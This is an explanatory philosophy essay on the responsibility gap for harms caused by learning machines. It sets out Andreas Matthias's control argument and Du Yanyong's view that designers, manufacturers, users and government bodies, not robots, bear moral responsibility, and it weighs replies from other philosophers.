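# Du Yanyong on moral responsibility and the responsibility gap for AI harms

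## What is the responsibility gap, and how did Du Yanyong come to write about it?

A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous system causes harm and no one appears to meet the conditions for being morally responsible for it. The problem can arise with anything from a lift that learns traffic patterns to an AI system that advises doctors. Du Yanyong (杜严勇), a Chinese philosopher of technology at Tongji University in Shanghai, has written about who should answer for such harm, and he places the responsibility on people and organisations.

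Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004) and illustrated it with a few cases. One is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony had been selling since 1999. AIBO could learn new words, and new ways of walking when its built-in gait worked badly on deep carpet. Matthias imagined a more advanced version that keeps adjusting its gait in the owner's home. It experiments and finds that galloping saves battery power by reducing friction with the floor. Then it runs into a small child and injures him. Nobody programmed the robot to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. The question is whether the manufacturer, the parents or no one is to blame.

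### What responsibility requires, and what it can mean

A person is morally responsible for something they did or failed to do when it is fitting to blame them, praise them or demand answers from them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could know and consider the possible consequences, and was free to act differently. Influence and freedom together make up the control condition, which requires that the person had enough control over the outcome to be responsible for it. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen.

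It can be hard to judge what someone should have known, because that depends partly on what others in the field have already learned. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, a piece of code that copies itself, and saw it spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today, but hardly anyone had experience with worms at the time, so it is debatable whether he was negligent. Similarly, the maker of the first robot dog to run into a child may have an excuse that the maker of the tenth would not.

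Asking who is responsible for the child's injury can also mean several things. The parents may want someone to blame. They may also want an explanation from someone who can tell them what the designers intended and why they believed the toy was safe. Matthias mentions both when he describes what it means to judge a person responsible. Blame and the duty to explain are forms of backward-looking responsibility, since they concern harm that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to foresee and prevent harm, and somebody presumably had such a duty before the toy went on sale. Legal liability, a duty under law to compensate or be punished, can exist without moral fault.

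Someone can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. A company may owe compensation for a defect that no reasonable test would have found. An engineer who skips a safety test has failed in a forward-looking duty even if, by luck, no child is ever hurt. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He separates them only where he has to, as when he remarks that one can ask who is morally responsible for a machine's damage even where nobody is liable under German law. His argument is almost entirely about responsibility after the event. If it succeeds, it shows that there may be nobody to blame for a harm, but it would take a further argument to show that nobody had a duty to prevent it.

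### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from how people already assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. By explaining in the operating manual what the machine will do, the manufacturer gives the operator control over it, and with control comes responsibility. The same rule applies to candles, even though they come without a manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame, because people don't expect candles to explode.

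Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm. Suppose a NASA technician on Earth is steering a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. No one is at fault, and society shares the cost, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases so common that they threaten both the consistency of ordinary moral judgement and the basis of legal liability.

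To show why, he supposes that the Mars vehicle has a program that learns. The vehicle stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle collected the data behind the bad choice on Mars, after the programming was finished.

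Matthias discusses programming techniques roughly in order of how much control the programmer loses. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and explain every step, so any error is the programmer's own. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from a store of explicit rules, the programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights. No one can interpret these directly, so people can only give the network test cases and observe its outputs. With reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error while in use, even testing has limited value because the weights keep changing afterwards. Errors also become unavoidable, because the system learns that an option is poor by trying it. In genetic programming, a simulated process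 of evolution writes the program, and the human designer may never understand the code. An autonomous agent can act where its maker cannot see it, so people learn of a fault too late to step in.

In Matthias's example, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a good deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the system will approach the shortest overall waiting time, but that proof does not allow anyone to predict or prevent this particular wait.

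The argument depends on six claims:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had sufficient control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. Makers and operators of ordinary machines meet this requirement, because those machines behave as specified.
3. Makers and operators of learning machines can neither predict nor control the particular behaviour that does the harm.
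4. Human supervision cannot restore the missing control, either in principle or at an acceptable cost.
5. No one else has enough control to take the place of the maker or the operator.
6. Society cannot realistically do without learning machines.

If the claims about control are true, no one can justly be held responsible for some harms, and society must either stop using the machines or face the gap. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to stop using them. He concludes that moral practice and legislation will have to address the gap, but he leaves open how.

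The claim about prediction is plausible for particular events but much less so for kinds of event. Matthias sees the difficulty. He imagines a manufacturer who knows that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and answers that a statistic is no guarantee against error. He also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point", though it may not be so different. The maker of the robot dog could not have foreseen the gallop, but it could have foreseen that a toy free to change its gait around small children would sooner or later move in some way that nobody had tested, and it had full control over whether to sell one. Whether that is enough for blame depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it, and Matthias does not settle this in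 the 2004 paper.

It also matters whether a machine keeps learning after sale. Matthias complains that nobody can read neural networks and that some of them keep changing. If the maker fixes the weights before sale, only the first complaint applies, and the maker can at least test the same system that the customer will use.

Matthias's main example on supervision is a program that identifies lung cancer cells in microscope images, meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. A human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but where such an expert is available, nobody needs the program. He adds machines that have better information than their operators, such as radar-based flight controls, and machines that are too fast or complicated to follow in real time, such as the control system for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. These points about supervision are reasonable,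 but the cancer program fits the argument about unpredictability rather badly. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. The false alarms are therefore a known result of a deliberate choice, which people can defend or criticise like any other. Matthias thinks that the programmer chose correctly and that society as a whole has accepted the remaining risk. But judging that the people involved acted well is different from finding that they had no control.

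Matthias gives the least support for his claim that society cannot do without learning machines. He cites planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis, and says that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. He may be right about those tasks, but the claim is harder to believe of a toy dog that changes its own gait. A society could well decide to use learning machines in some areas and not others.

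### Du Yanyong's work on the question

Du answers the responsibility gap by arguing that when a robot or AI system causes harm, moral responsibility falls on the people and organisations around it, and never on the machine alone. He developed this position for robots in a 2017 paper. Anyone who gives this kind of answer has to reject part of what Matthias says about control, and hold either that somebody did have enough control or that responsibility requires less control than Matthias supposes.

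In April 2022, Du also published a paper on sex robots in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, a Chinese journal for the philosophy, history and sociology of science and technology. The journal's page for him lists his post as the School of Marxism at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In the paper, Du addresses disputes over objectification, consent, deception and social isolation. Among other measures, he recommends building these robots as artificial moral agents, meaning machines that follow moral norms in their behaviour. Building them this way need not make the machines themselves answerable. If a designer builds a robot to respect a refusal and it fails to do so, the designer still has to explain why.

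Du also wrote about AI more broadly in the same years. He and Wu Hong published a paper in 2021 on how to get from principles of AI ethics to action, and in 2022 he wrote about why some people distrust algorithms while others welcome them. By January 2025 he was a distinguished professor in Tongji's School of Humanities, specializing in the ethics of science and technology.

Du planned a group of three papers that the journal ran that month on the theory and practice of governing AI by ethical means. The editor's note divides research on AI governance into ethical and legal branches. According to the note, the ethical branch will remain important for a long time because it is more flexible and can respond faster than law. This fits Du's emphasis on moral responsibility over legal liability. In the opening paper, *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia (2025) looks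 ahead to machines with purposes and values of their own, and proposes that humans and such machines should benefit from and recognise one another. Such machines would make Du's view somewhat harder to defend, since the case for keeping all responsibility with humans is easiest to make while machines have no purposes of their own. In another of the three papers, *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng report a survey in which the question of who bears responsibility ranked fourth among the public's concerns about AI, after transparency, fair algorithms and the protection of jobs.

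Du's contribution to the group was a paper written with Yang. *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance* (Yang and Du, 2025) examines ethics washing, the practice of using misleading means to present a product or company as ethical while leaving the ethical problem unsolved. The subject is close to his earlier one, because if companies are among those who must answer for what AI does, it matters whether their claims to be acting responsibly are true.

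In June 2026, Lv and Du (2026) published a second joint paper, *Ethical Dilemmas and Governance of Paternalism in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, about AI systems that in effect make medical decisions for patients and doctors. A major project of China's National Social Science Fund, on preventing the ethical risks of AI, funded both papers. Each paper's first author was a doctoral student at Tongji, so some of the claims may not be Du's own.

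Lv and Du explicitly describe a responsibility gap (责任空档) in the medical paper. They write that a medical AI system cannot answer for the consequences of its decisions, and that when those decisions are unjust, it is hard to trace the injustice to any individual because the technology combines so many links. This differs somewhat from the difficulty Matthias described and is closer to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one can tell who was responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates that problem with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The machine did not learn, but its software had errors, its makers tested it too little and exaggerated its reliability, and the follow-up of accident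 reports was inadequate. Several people could have acted differently, and it was hard to decide how much each of them should answer for. In the case of the robot dog, Matthias doubts that anyone had enough control to answer at all.

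## Whom does Du hold responsible when a robot does harm, and why?

Du published his main answer in November 2017, in a six-page paper for a Chinese journal on science and science policy. Du (2017), in *机器人伦理中的道德责任问题研究* (*On the Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics*), makes four claims, in this order:

1. Robots are becoming more autonomous and better at learning, but this does not mean that a robot can bear moral responsibility on its own.
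2. The people and organisations connected with robot technology should bear it instead.
3. To avoid "organised irresponsibility", society has to make clear what designers, manufacturers, users, government bodies and other organisations are each responsible for, and set up concrete mechanisms for making them bear it.
4. Most legal scholars who study driverless cars would hold the manufacturer, the seller and the user liable for accidents, and do not think that the car can be liable at all.

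Du's English abstract names only the designer, the manufacturer and the user. Suppose a government agency had approved the toy robot dog in Matthias's example without asking whether its gait could change after sale. The agency would share responsibility under the Chinese list but not under the English one. The Chinese list is probably the better guide to Du's view, since his worry about organised irresponsibility is largely about institutions.

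### Why the robot cannot answer for itself

Du assigns responsibility to people and organisations and gives the robot no share. He writes that a robot cannot bear responsibility "independently" (独立). Taken alone, that statement would allow people and machines to share responsibility, which Luo and Li (2026), in *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, expect to happen once AI becomes more capable.

This is a reconstruction of what his reasoning might be. A robot is autonomous if it acts without step-by-step instructions, and it learns if its behaviour changes with experience. The robot dog has both abilities, but it doesn't understand that a child can be hurt, and it would be pointless for the parents to blame it or demand an explanation from it. A robot can therefore become much more autonomous and much better at learning without coming any closer to being responsible.

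Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, reach a similar conclusion using the philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical agents. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose use has ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent avoids certain wrongs because its makers built it that way, and an explicit ethical agent can apply moral rules to a case. A full ethical agent also has self-awareness, free will and understanding. Cheng and Zhang think current AI is at most an explicit ethical agent. Moor thought machines were unlikely to become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future.

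This was easier to accept in 2017, when few robots could say anything about their own behaviour. Language models can now give reasons on request, and Cheng and Zhang mention experiments in which people rated a model's moral answers as more virtuous than those of humans. They reply that a machine can imitate the language of caring without caring, and that it does not know what its actions mean. They may be right, but their argument then depends on consciousness, which is much harder to check than autonomy or learning. Du makes the more cautious claim that autonomy and learning are not enough for responsibility, and leaves open what would be.

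Du also holds organisations responsible, which raises a different difficulty. Like a robot, a company is not conscious, at least not in the way its employees are. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, points out that people generally regard companies as moral agents, and asks why machines should be different if something non-human can be responsible. If Du excludes robots because they lack understanding, the same reason seems to exclude manufacturers and ministries.

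The best reply is probably that a company has people who can listen to a complaint, find out why the product failed and change how the company works, whereas a robot dog contains nobody who could do this for it. This reply makes an organisation's responsibility depend on that of its members, so Du would have to say which people inside a manufacturer or agency should answer for the harm.

### Organised irresponsibility

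Even if the robot is not responsible, the people around it may not be either. Matthias would say that in some cases nobody is. Du therefore needs a further reason for his claim that people and organisations should bear the responsibility, and what reason he needs depends on what he means by "bear". The Chinese verb, 承担, means to take something on, such as a task or a debt. Du could mean that they deserve blame when a robot does harm, or that they ought to accept certain duties and be ready to answer for them. On the second reading, he is proposing how society should arrange responsibility, and he does not have to show that anyone controlled the robot's every move. His call for clear assignments and concrete mechanisms fits this reading better, because it treats responsibility as something that still has to be arranged.

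The phrase "organised irresponsibility" suggests the same conclusion. It comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who used it in the title of a 1988 book on nuclear, chemical and genetic hazards. Beck argued that courts and regulators still look for a single culprit and proof that it caused the particular damage, although modern hazards usually come from many sources at once. If several factories release the same pollutant, each can object that nobody has traced the damage to it, and adding more polluters makes each one harder to blame. This can happen without rule-breaking or conspiracy, through the ordinary division of work among respectable institutions.

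Something similar could happen if a delivery robot knocked down a pedestrian. The designer might blame the manufacturer for fitting a cheaper sensor, while the manufacturer replies that the sensor met the government's standard, the government agency says it relied on the manufacturer's tests, and the shop that used the robot says it followed the manual. All of them may be telling the truth, but each also controlled part of what went wrong. No one had that control in the case of a robot dog that changes its gait unpredictably, so Du's remedy suits the delivery robot better than the robot dog. If society had decided beforehand who must check that a sensor is good enough for a crowded pavement, that party could not shift responsibility to the others.

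The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes similar advice about computers in general: when a new technology changes people's roles, someone has to spell out their new responsibilities.

Chinese policy offers some examples of possible concrete mechanisms. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), a Xinmin Evening News article on the ethics of technology, describes government measures that make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for managing the ethics of their own AI work. Those with the means should set up a committee of experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law to train staff and follow projects from start to finish. The measures also call for logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems, so that investigators can trace a problem to the exact stage and the person responsible for it.

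Logs would help a lot with the delivery robot, because they would show who chose the sensor and on what evidence. They would help less with the robot dog. A log might show that the dog's gait changed three weeks after the sale without anyone ordering it, but the parents would not know whom to ask about the change unless someone had already decided who is responsible for what the toy learns at home.

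There is also good reason to keep government bodies on the list. Luo and Mei, in *自动驾驶无需高阶道德算法吗？*, argue that the government should set one compulsory industry standard for the moral algorithms of driverless cars. If it did, it would be hard to blame the manufacturer alone for a car that did what the standard required. The officials who wrote the standard would have made the moral choice and would owe the public an explanation.

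### What driverless-car law can show

Du supports his view with the opinions of legal scholars on driverless cars. In his English abstract, he writes that most of them would hold the manufacturer, seller and user liable, not the car, and that this "prove[s] the rationality" of his way of distributing moral responsibility. In the Chinese abstract, he reports the same majority but doesn't claim that it proves anything, which is easier to defend.

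Only manufacturers and users appear on both Du's list of morally responsible parties and the lawyers' list. The lawyers also name sellers, while Du also names designers and government bodies. The majority legal view therefore does not directly support his inclusion of designers and government bodies.

The case of the seller also shows why legal liability is a poor guide to moral fault. Under Chinese product liability law, someone injured by a defective product can claim from either the manufacturer or the seller, so the victim doesn't have to find out where the defect arose. A seller who pays for a defect that the manufacturer caused can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The seller's liability is therefore no reason to think the seller did anything wrong, and a seller who had to pay could reasonably feel no guilt.

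It is equally risky to draw a moral conclusion from the car's lack of legal liability. A car owns nothing and cannot pay damages, which is a sufficient practical reason to sue someone else. A legislature could change that by making each car a legal person, as companies already are, and giving it its own insurance fund. The car would then be liable, but it would understand no more about the accident than it does now. So whether a machine is legally liable doesn't show whether it is morally responsible.

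Wang's *人工智能伦理治理与人工智能法治的对齐* treats the ethical governance of AI and its legal regulation as two things that people still have to align. If the two can diverge, agreement among lawyers is at best weak evidence for a moral claim.

The legal debate is useful to Du because it suggests that people can divide up the costs of an autonomous machine's accidents without treating the machine as one of the parties. Luo and Mei add that the more intelligent driverless cars become, the earlier people settle who bears the risk, so that this is decided before any accident. They insist that this does not make the suppliers of algorithms guilty from the outset. Such an arrangement is close to what Du wants for moral responsibility, provided that "responsible" means having a duty to answer and not yet being to blame.

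Users are the hardest group on Du's list to justify holding responsible, because a passenger in a fully driverless car doesn't drive it. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants on how people judge such passengers. They described the same injury to a pedestrian and varied the passenger, who was either the owner of a private driverless car, a customer in a driverless taxi or a customer in an ordinary taxi. Although none of the three could directly control the vehicle, participants assigned more responsibility to the people in the driverless vehicles than to the ordinary taxi passenger. The result held for participants from China and South Korea, and whether or not the passenger was in the car.

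Participants did not think that the people in driverless vehicles had more control over the driving. Zhai and colleagues contrast this with ethical and legal analyses, which usually excuse people for harm beyond their control. Their experiments are a warning against relying on what most people think, and Du's appeal to the majority of legal scholars also relies on majority opinion, though that of experts. The experiments also suggest that "user" is too broad a category. An owner who ignores a recall notice has failed to do something he could have done, but it is hard to see what someone who only hailed a driverless taxi has done wrong.

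### Responsibility before any harm

In 2018 Du published a paper on forward-looking moral responsibility in AI research (论人工智能研究中的前瞻性道德责任) in the Journal of Shanghai Normal University. Forward-looking responsibility helps Du's position because a duty to prevent harm requires a different kind of control from the one Matthias found missing.

The maker of the robot dog can limit the toy's top speed without predicting the gallop. It can also test the toy in homes with small children, and send out an update or stop selling the toy after the first report of an accident. Parents can keep the dog away from a toddler while it is trying out new movements. These duties require the ability to step in, which people often have even when they can't say what the machine will do next. Someone who neglects such a duty can be to blame for the neglect. But if everyone has done what they should and a child still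 gets hurt, forward-looking responsibility gives no grounds for blaming anyone.

The idea is hard to apply to research. People do experiments because they don't know how they will turn out, and someone who develops a general learning method can't list all the products that will later use it. It would be unreasonable to expect that researcher to foresee a galloping toy, but more reasonable to expect them to publish the method's known weaknesses and the toy company to read about them.

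*Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, an article from Lund University in Sweden, considers whether such duties are burdens or assets for those who hold them. They can be both, since a company that has to design its own safety tests must pay for them but also gets to decide what counts as safe. Dividing up responsibilities as Du proposes therefore also divides up influence, and the manufacturer may welcome more of that influence.

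By 2022, prevention had become central to Du's work. In *An Analysis of Fundamental Issues in the Research of Artificial Intelligence*, Du (2022) argues that research on preventing AI's ethical risks was still at an early stage, and that its priorities should include a broader theoretical foundation, risk evaluation and ethical design. A paper on sex robots from the same year shows what he thinks ethical design might involve.

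### Can a robot be a moral agent without being responsible?

Du (2022), in *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections*, starts from the fact that companies had already begun to sell sex robots. In surveys in many countries, some people, though not a high percentage, thought they would have sex with one. Du considers whether people should campaign against the robots and recommends ways to make them less risky. He wants designers to build them as artificial moral agents, and he calls for a limit that nobody may cross in developing or using them, better ethical norms and a comprehensive system for preventing risks.

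Others had made similar proposals. Sullins (2012), in *Robots, Love, and Sex*, argued that the principles of machine ethics should help shape machines that mimic and manipulate human emotions to make their users feel love. Headleand, Teahan and ap Cenydd (2019) responded to calls for a ban by suggesting that developers could build ethical safeguards into the robots. Anco Peeters and Pim Haselager more specifically suggested sex robots that can grant or withhold consent and teach sex education, according to The College Fix's *‘Divorced from reality,’ says critical law professor*.

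Du can use Moor's distinction to call a robot a moral agent and still deny, without contradiction, that it can be responsible. A robot that applies a rule about consent is an explicit ethical agent, even if it lacks the self-awareness, free will and understanding of a full agent. Heather Roff, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, goes further in Carnegie Council's *Making AI Work, Ethically & Responsibly* (2019). She thinks people should stop worrying about whether AI will become a moral agent and ask how to program it to be morally safe. Du could accept this advice and keep his whole proposal, even if he gave up the term "moral agent".

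Du might do well to give up the term "artificial moral agent", because it can mislead people in practice. Cheng and Zhang cite a study in which people tended to blame robots when an interaction went wrong, because they credited the robots with human-like minds. They warn that calling AI a moral agent can weaken the demand for answers from the humans and institutions behind it. The danger seems especially great with sex robots, which manufacturers design to look and act like people. If a sex robot misses a sign of distress and hurts someone, its manufacturer might well say that the robot made a bad decision. Du's term would then give manufacturers a new way to pass on the blame, which in 2017 he hoped to prevent.

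Ho (2020), in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義*, rejects the idea that the moral rules for humans apply equally to robots. He draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained attitudes such as resentment as part of the relationships between people. Ho argues that robots are not persons and cannot take part in such relationships. He concludes that robots should face stricter limits than humans on paternalism (overriding people's wishes for their own good).

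If Ho is right, designers cannot simply copy human norms into a sex robot. A person's refusal protects that person, but if a robot has no wishes, its refusal has to serve some other purpose, such as discouraging its user from ignoring refusals by people. Whether it would do so needs to be tested, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a product should try to improve its owner's character at all. The designer has to take a position on both questions before writing the rule for refusals.

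## Does sharing responsibility among people and organisations close the gap?

Even if Du named everyone involved with a robot, that would not by itself show that any of them is responsible for the harm it did. A 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog raises this difficulty for software that makes decisions in place of people. If neither the institution that uses the software nor the programmers who wrote it meet the control and knowledge conditions, sharing the blame between them means blaming more people who don't deserve it.

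The objection does not affect the duties people have before any harm occurs. But the parents of an injured child will probably want to know whether anyone did wrong, and to answer them Du needs to say when a person on his list is at fault.

### Fault in releasing an unpredictable system

Du's best reply is that people control more than the machine's movements, since they also decide whether to release it, where it may operate and how much it may change by itself. Someone who releases a system they know to be unpredictable among people who can't protect themselves may be at fault for that decision. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (Hou 侯, 2022), a Japanese-language survey of Chinese AI ethics, reports that Du had already suggested something similar in 2016. He proposed limits on where people use AI and how intelligent they make it, because its development brings unpredictable risks. Du thus sees a reason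 for restraint in the same unpredictability that Matthias's manufacturer offers as an excuse.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI law and ethics, defends this kind of reply with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that he is responsible, and that people who use autonomous systems are responsible in the same way, because they can't know when or where an accident will happen but they know, or should know, what kinds of accident are possible.

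The example is persuasive mainly because his driving seems reckless. Suppose he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had declared him fit to drive. He would still know of a small risk, but he would be much harder to blame. Every driver knows they might hit a cyclist. If taking a known risk were enough for responsibility, as the Cambridge chapter holds, even the most careful driver would deserve to be a candidate for punishment after an unavoidable crash.

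The reply therefore needs to show that the risk was unreasonable. A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

1. The people who released the system could foresee the kind of harm it might do, even though they couldn't predict its particular actions.
2. They could have held it back, tested it for longer or restricted its use.
3. Given the likely harms and benefits, it was wrong to release it as they did.
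4. The harm that followed was of the kind that made the release wrong.

If these are all true, it is fair to blame them. The third premise is usually the hardest to establish. Showing that a system is unpredictable doesn't establish it, because an unpredictable system, such as a program that finds tumours, may still be well worth using. The fourth rules out blame for unrelated accidents. Suppose a toy company never tests how its robot dog moves around children, and the dog's battery catches fire because of a hidden defect in a part bought from a supplier. The missing tests are no reason to blame the company for the fire.

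Du can't use this argument to decide whom to approach first when several people took part in the release. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily did something that put the situation out of control, and who expected to benefit personally from doing it. Gong thinks that, in theory, every apparent gap involves at least one such person. A company that sells a self-modifying toy for profit is an obvious candidate.

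The condition about benefit is more doubtful. Someone who gives a hospital an untested robot, expecting nothing in return, may be just as careless as a company that sells one. Expected profit is a good reason to make someone pay for the damage, because it seems unfair to keep the gains from a risk and leave the losses to others. But it is much weaker evidence that they did wrong. Gong's rule also doesn't take into account whether the risk was reasonable, so it works better as a way to decide who should take on responsibility than as a test of who deserves blame.

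Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, instead argues that Matthias requires too much control for responsibility, because partial or indirect control is also enough. A person can have this weaker control over an autonomous system if the system is part of a larger arrangement that, as a whole, responds to that person's moral reasons. For example, a hospital might let a program sort scans by urgency while doctors choose the threshold, review a sample and switch the program off if it starts to miss serious cases. If such an arrangement causes unacceptable harm, Khomkhunsorn attributes the harm to a failure by the people who designed, ran or supervised it, and concludes that there is no gap in blame.

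But not every system has such an arrangement. Khomkhunsorn assumes that people will keep some control, because there would be little justification for building a system that nobody could control. This is a good reason not to build one, but people sometimes build things without much justification. If the makers had no meaningful control, they may be to blame for going ahead without it, but that again depends on whether the release was reasonable.

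### When nobody was at fault

Sometimes a machine hurts someone even though releasing it was reasonable and everyone took proper care. Khomkhunsorn calls this blameless harm, which occurs when the people involved didn't intend the harm, weren't negligent or reckless, and faced an accident entirely beyond their control. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road may still kill a pedestrian who runs out in front of the car. It would be unfair to insist that somebody must be to blame in such cases.

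Matthias could agree, since he worried that learning machines would make such accidents very common. Anyone who calls the harm blameless therefore accepts much of what he said about control, and disagrees with him only about whether it matters that nobody is to blame.

The Cambridge chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, but gives two reasons why this need not be a problem. First, people can prevent the harm from happening again without punishing anyone. For example, if a hiring program ignores every application from a woman, a programmer may be able to correct it. Second, punishment affirms the victim's dignity, but other things, such as a funeral, can do so too.

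The first reason is fairly convincing, though somebody must still have a duty to correct the program. The second is weaker, because a family needs the company's help to find out why the machine killed their daughter, even if they don't need it to hold a funeral. If the company refused to explain, it would not be showing her much respect, even if it sent flowers.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), offers a way to require that explanation even from people who did nothing wrong. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver is still morally answerable to the child's parents, because he caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. If the parents ask, the driver must explain himself, though he may only be able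 to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

Kiener's argument builds on an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone fails to do something they had a reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took precautions to avoid hitting anyone, but he hit and killed a child. The next best thing he can do is face the parents, explain what happened and assure them that he took their child's safety seriously. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, most people would find him callous. Kiener says this is the best explanation of what the driver owes, not a conclusive argument.

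Kiener then applies the idea to a driverless car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short break in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each fully answerable for the crash, because responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it. If instead Dan's settings had caused the crash, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused it otherwise, only Dan would be answerable.

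On this view, AI produces an abundance of responsible people, because engineers, testers, regulators, users and executives all have some obligation to guard against accidents, and many of them will have contributed to any particular one. This gives Du the reason he most needs for thinking that everyone on his list might owe an answer even if they don't meet Matthias's conditions, but it doesn't show that any of them is to blame. Kiener replies that there is a responsibility gap only if responsibility is needed as well as absent, and that it is unclear why people would still need blame once others had answered to them properly. But blame may still be appropriate if the answers reveal that someone was at fault.

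Sharing responsibility among many people creates another difficulty, because nobody can make hundreds of people answer for one crash, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can volunteer to take responsibility, which allows others to hold them answerable without injustice. But it would be optimistic to rely on volunteers. Du's proposal to divide up responsibilities beforehand seems better here, because the choice of who answers first would then not be arbitrary.

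People who owe an explanation may also not believe that they owe one. Khomkhunsorn considers this more urgent than any gap in blame. People who work with reliable machines tend to trust them over their own judgement, stop checking for errors and gradually lose the skill to notice errors. They may come to feel that the machine is in charge and that its results are not theirs to explain. Khomkhunsorn calls this an accountability gap. It leads to a gap in active responsibility, where people stop taking the initiative to prevent harm and stop recognising that others may hold them to account.

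These are gaps in a different sense from Matthias's, because a doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis without thinking still owes the patient an explanation, whether or not the doctor feels obliged to give one. But these gaps make it risky for Du to give users much of the responsibility. If reliable machines predictably make people less attentive, supervisors probably won't stay alert enough to catch every mistake, and a designer who relies on them to do so is partly at fault for the mistakes they miss.

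### Chinese views that give the machine a larger part

Du does not include the machine among the parties who share responsibility. Duan Weiwen, another Chinese philosopher of technology, comes close to agreeing. According to Hou, Duan described AI in 2017 as a pseudo-subject, which people design to behave as if it had a will. He wanted to separate responsibility for controlling such a system from responsibility for designing it. Others attribute more responsibility to the machine than Du and Duan do.

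*On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper from Shanghai University's philosophy department, rejects both the view that intelligent machines are slaves and the view that they are moral agents in their own right. It proposes an "extended agent" that includes other people and non-human entities, and assigns responsibility for what a machine does to all the responsible parties connected with it. This is attractive because it matches how the harm comes about. When a doctor and a diagnostic program together miss a cancer, neither the doctor's decision nor the program's output alone explains the mistake, so it makes sense to judge them as a unit.

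However, a unit can't answer the patient. Someone has to speak for it, and at present only a person can. If the program takes a share of the responsibility, nobody can discharge that share. If all of it goes to the people, the proposal is very close to Du's, and the extended agent is mainly a way to describe how the people and the machine produced the harm.

In *Technological delegation and moral responsibility in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Qu (2025) is more aware of this danger. Qu prefers to say that people delegate tasks to AI rather than that AI acts as their agent, because AI has no intentions of its own and no obligation to pursue anyone's interests. AI can take over parts of a plan, especially actions that a machine can copy exactly, but not the plan itself. Delegation also distances people from the results of what they started, which makes it easier to deny responsibility.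 Qu argues that responsibility belongs first to humans and machines jointly, because they produce good and bad results by working together.

Qu recognises that everyone involved can use joint responsibility as an excuse, and so divides it again. Each actor or "quasi-actor" receives a share based on how much it took part and contributed to the outcome, and each should also accept the responsibilities of its social role. The rule about social roles is close to Du's division by role. The rule about contribution works badly if the machine counts as a contributor, because people's shares shrink as they hand over more of the task. A company could then reduce its responsibility by automating more. Qu could avoid this by adopting Kiener's view that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, but then there would be no fixed total to divide.

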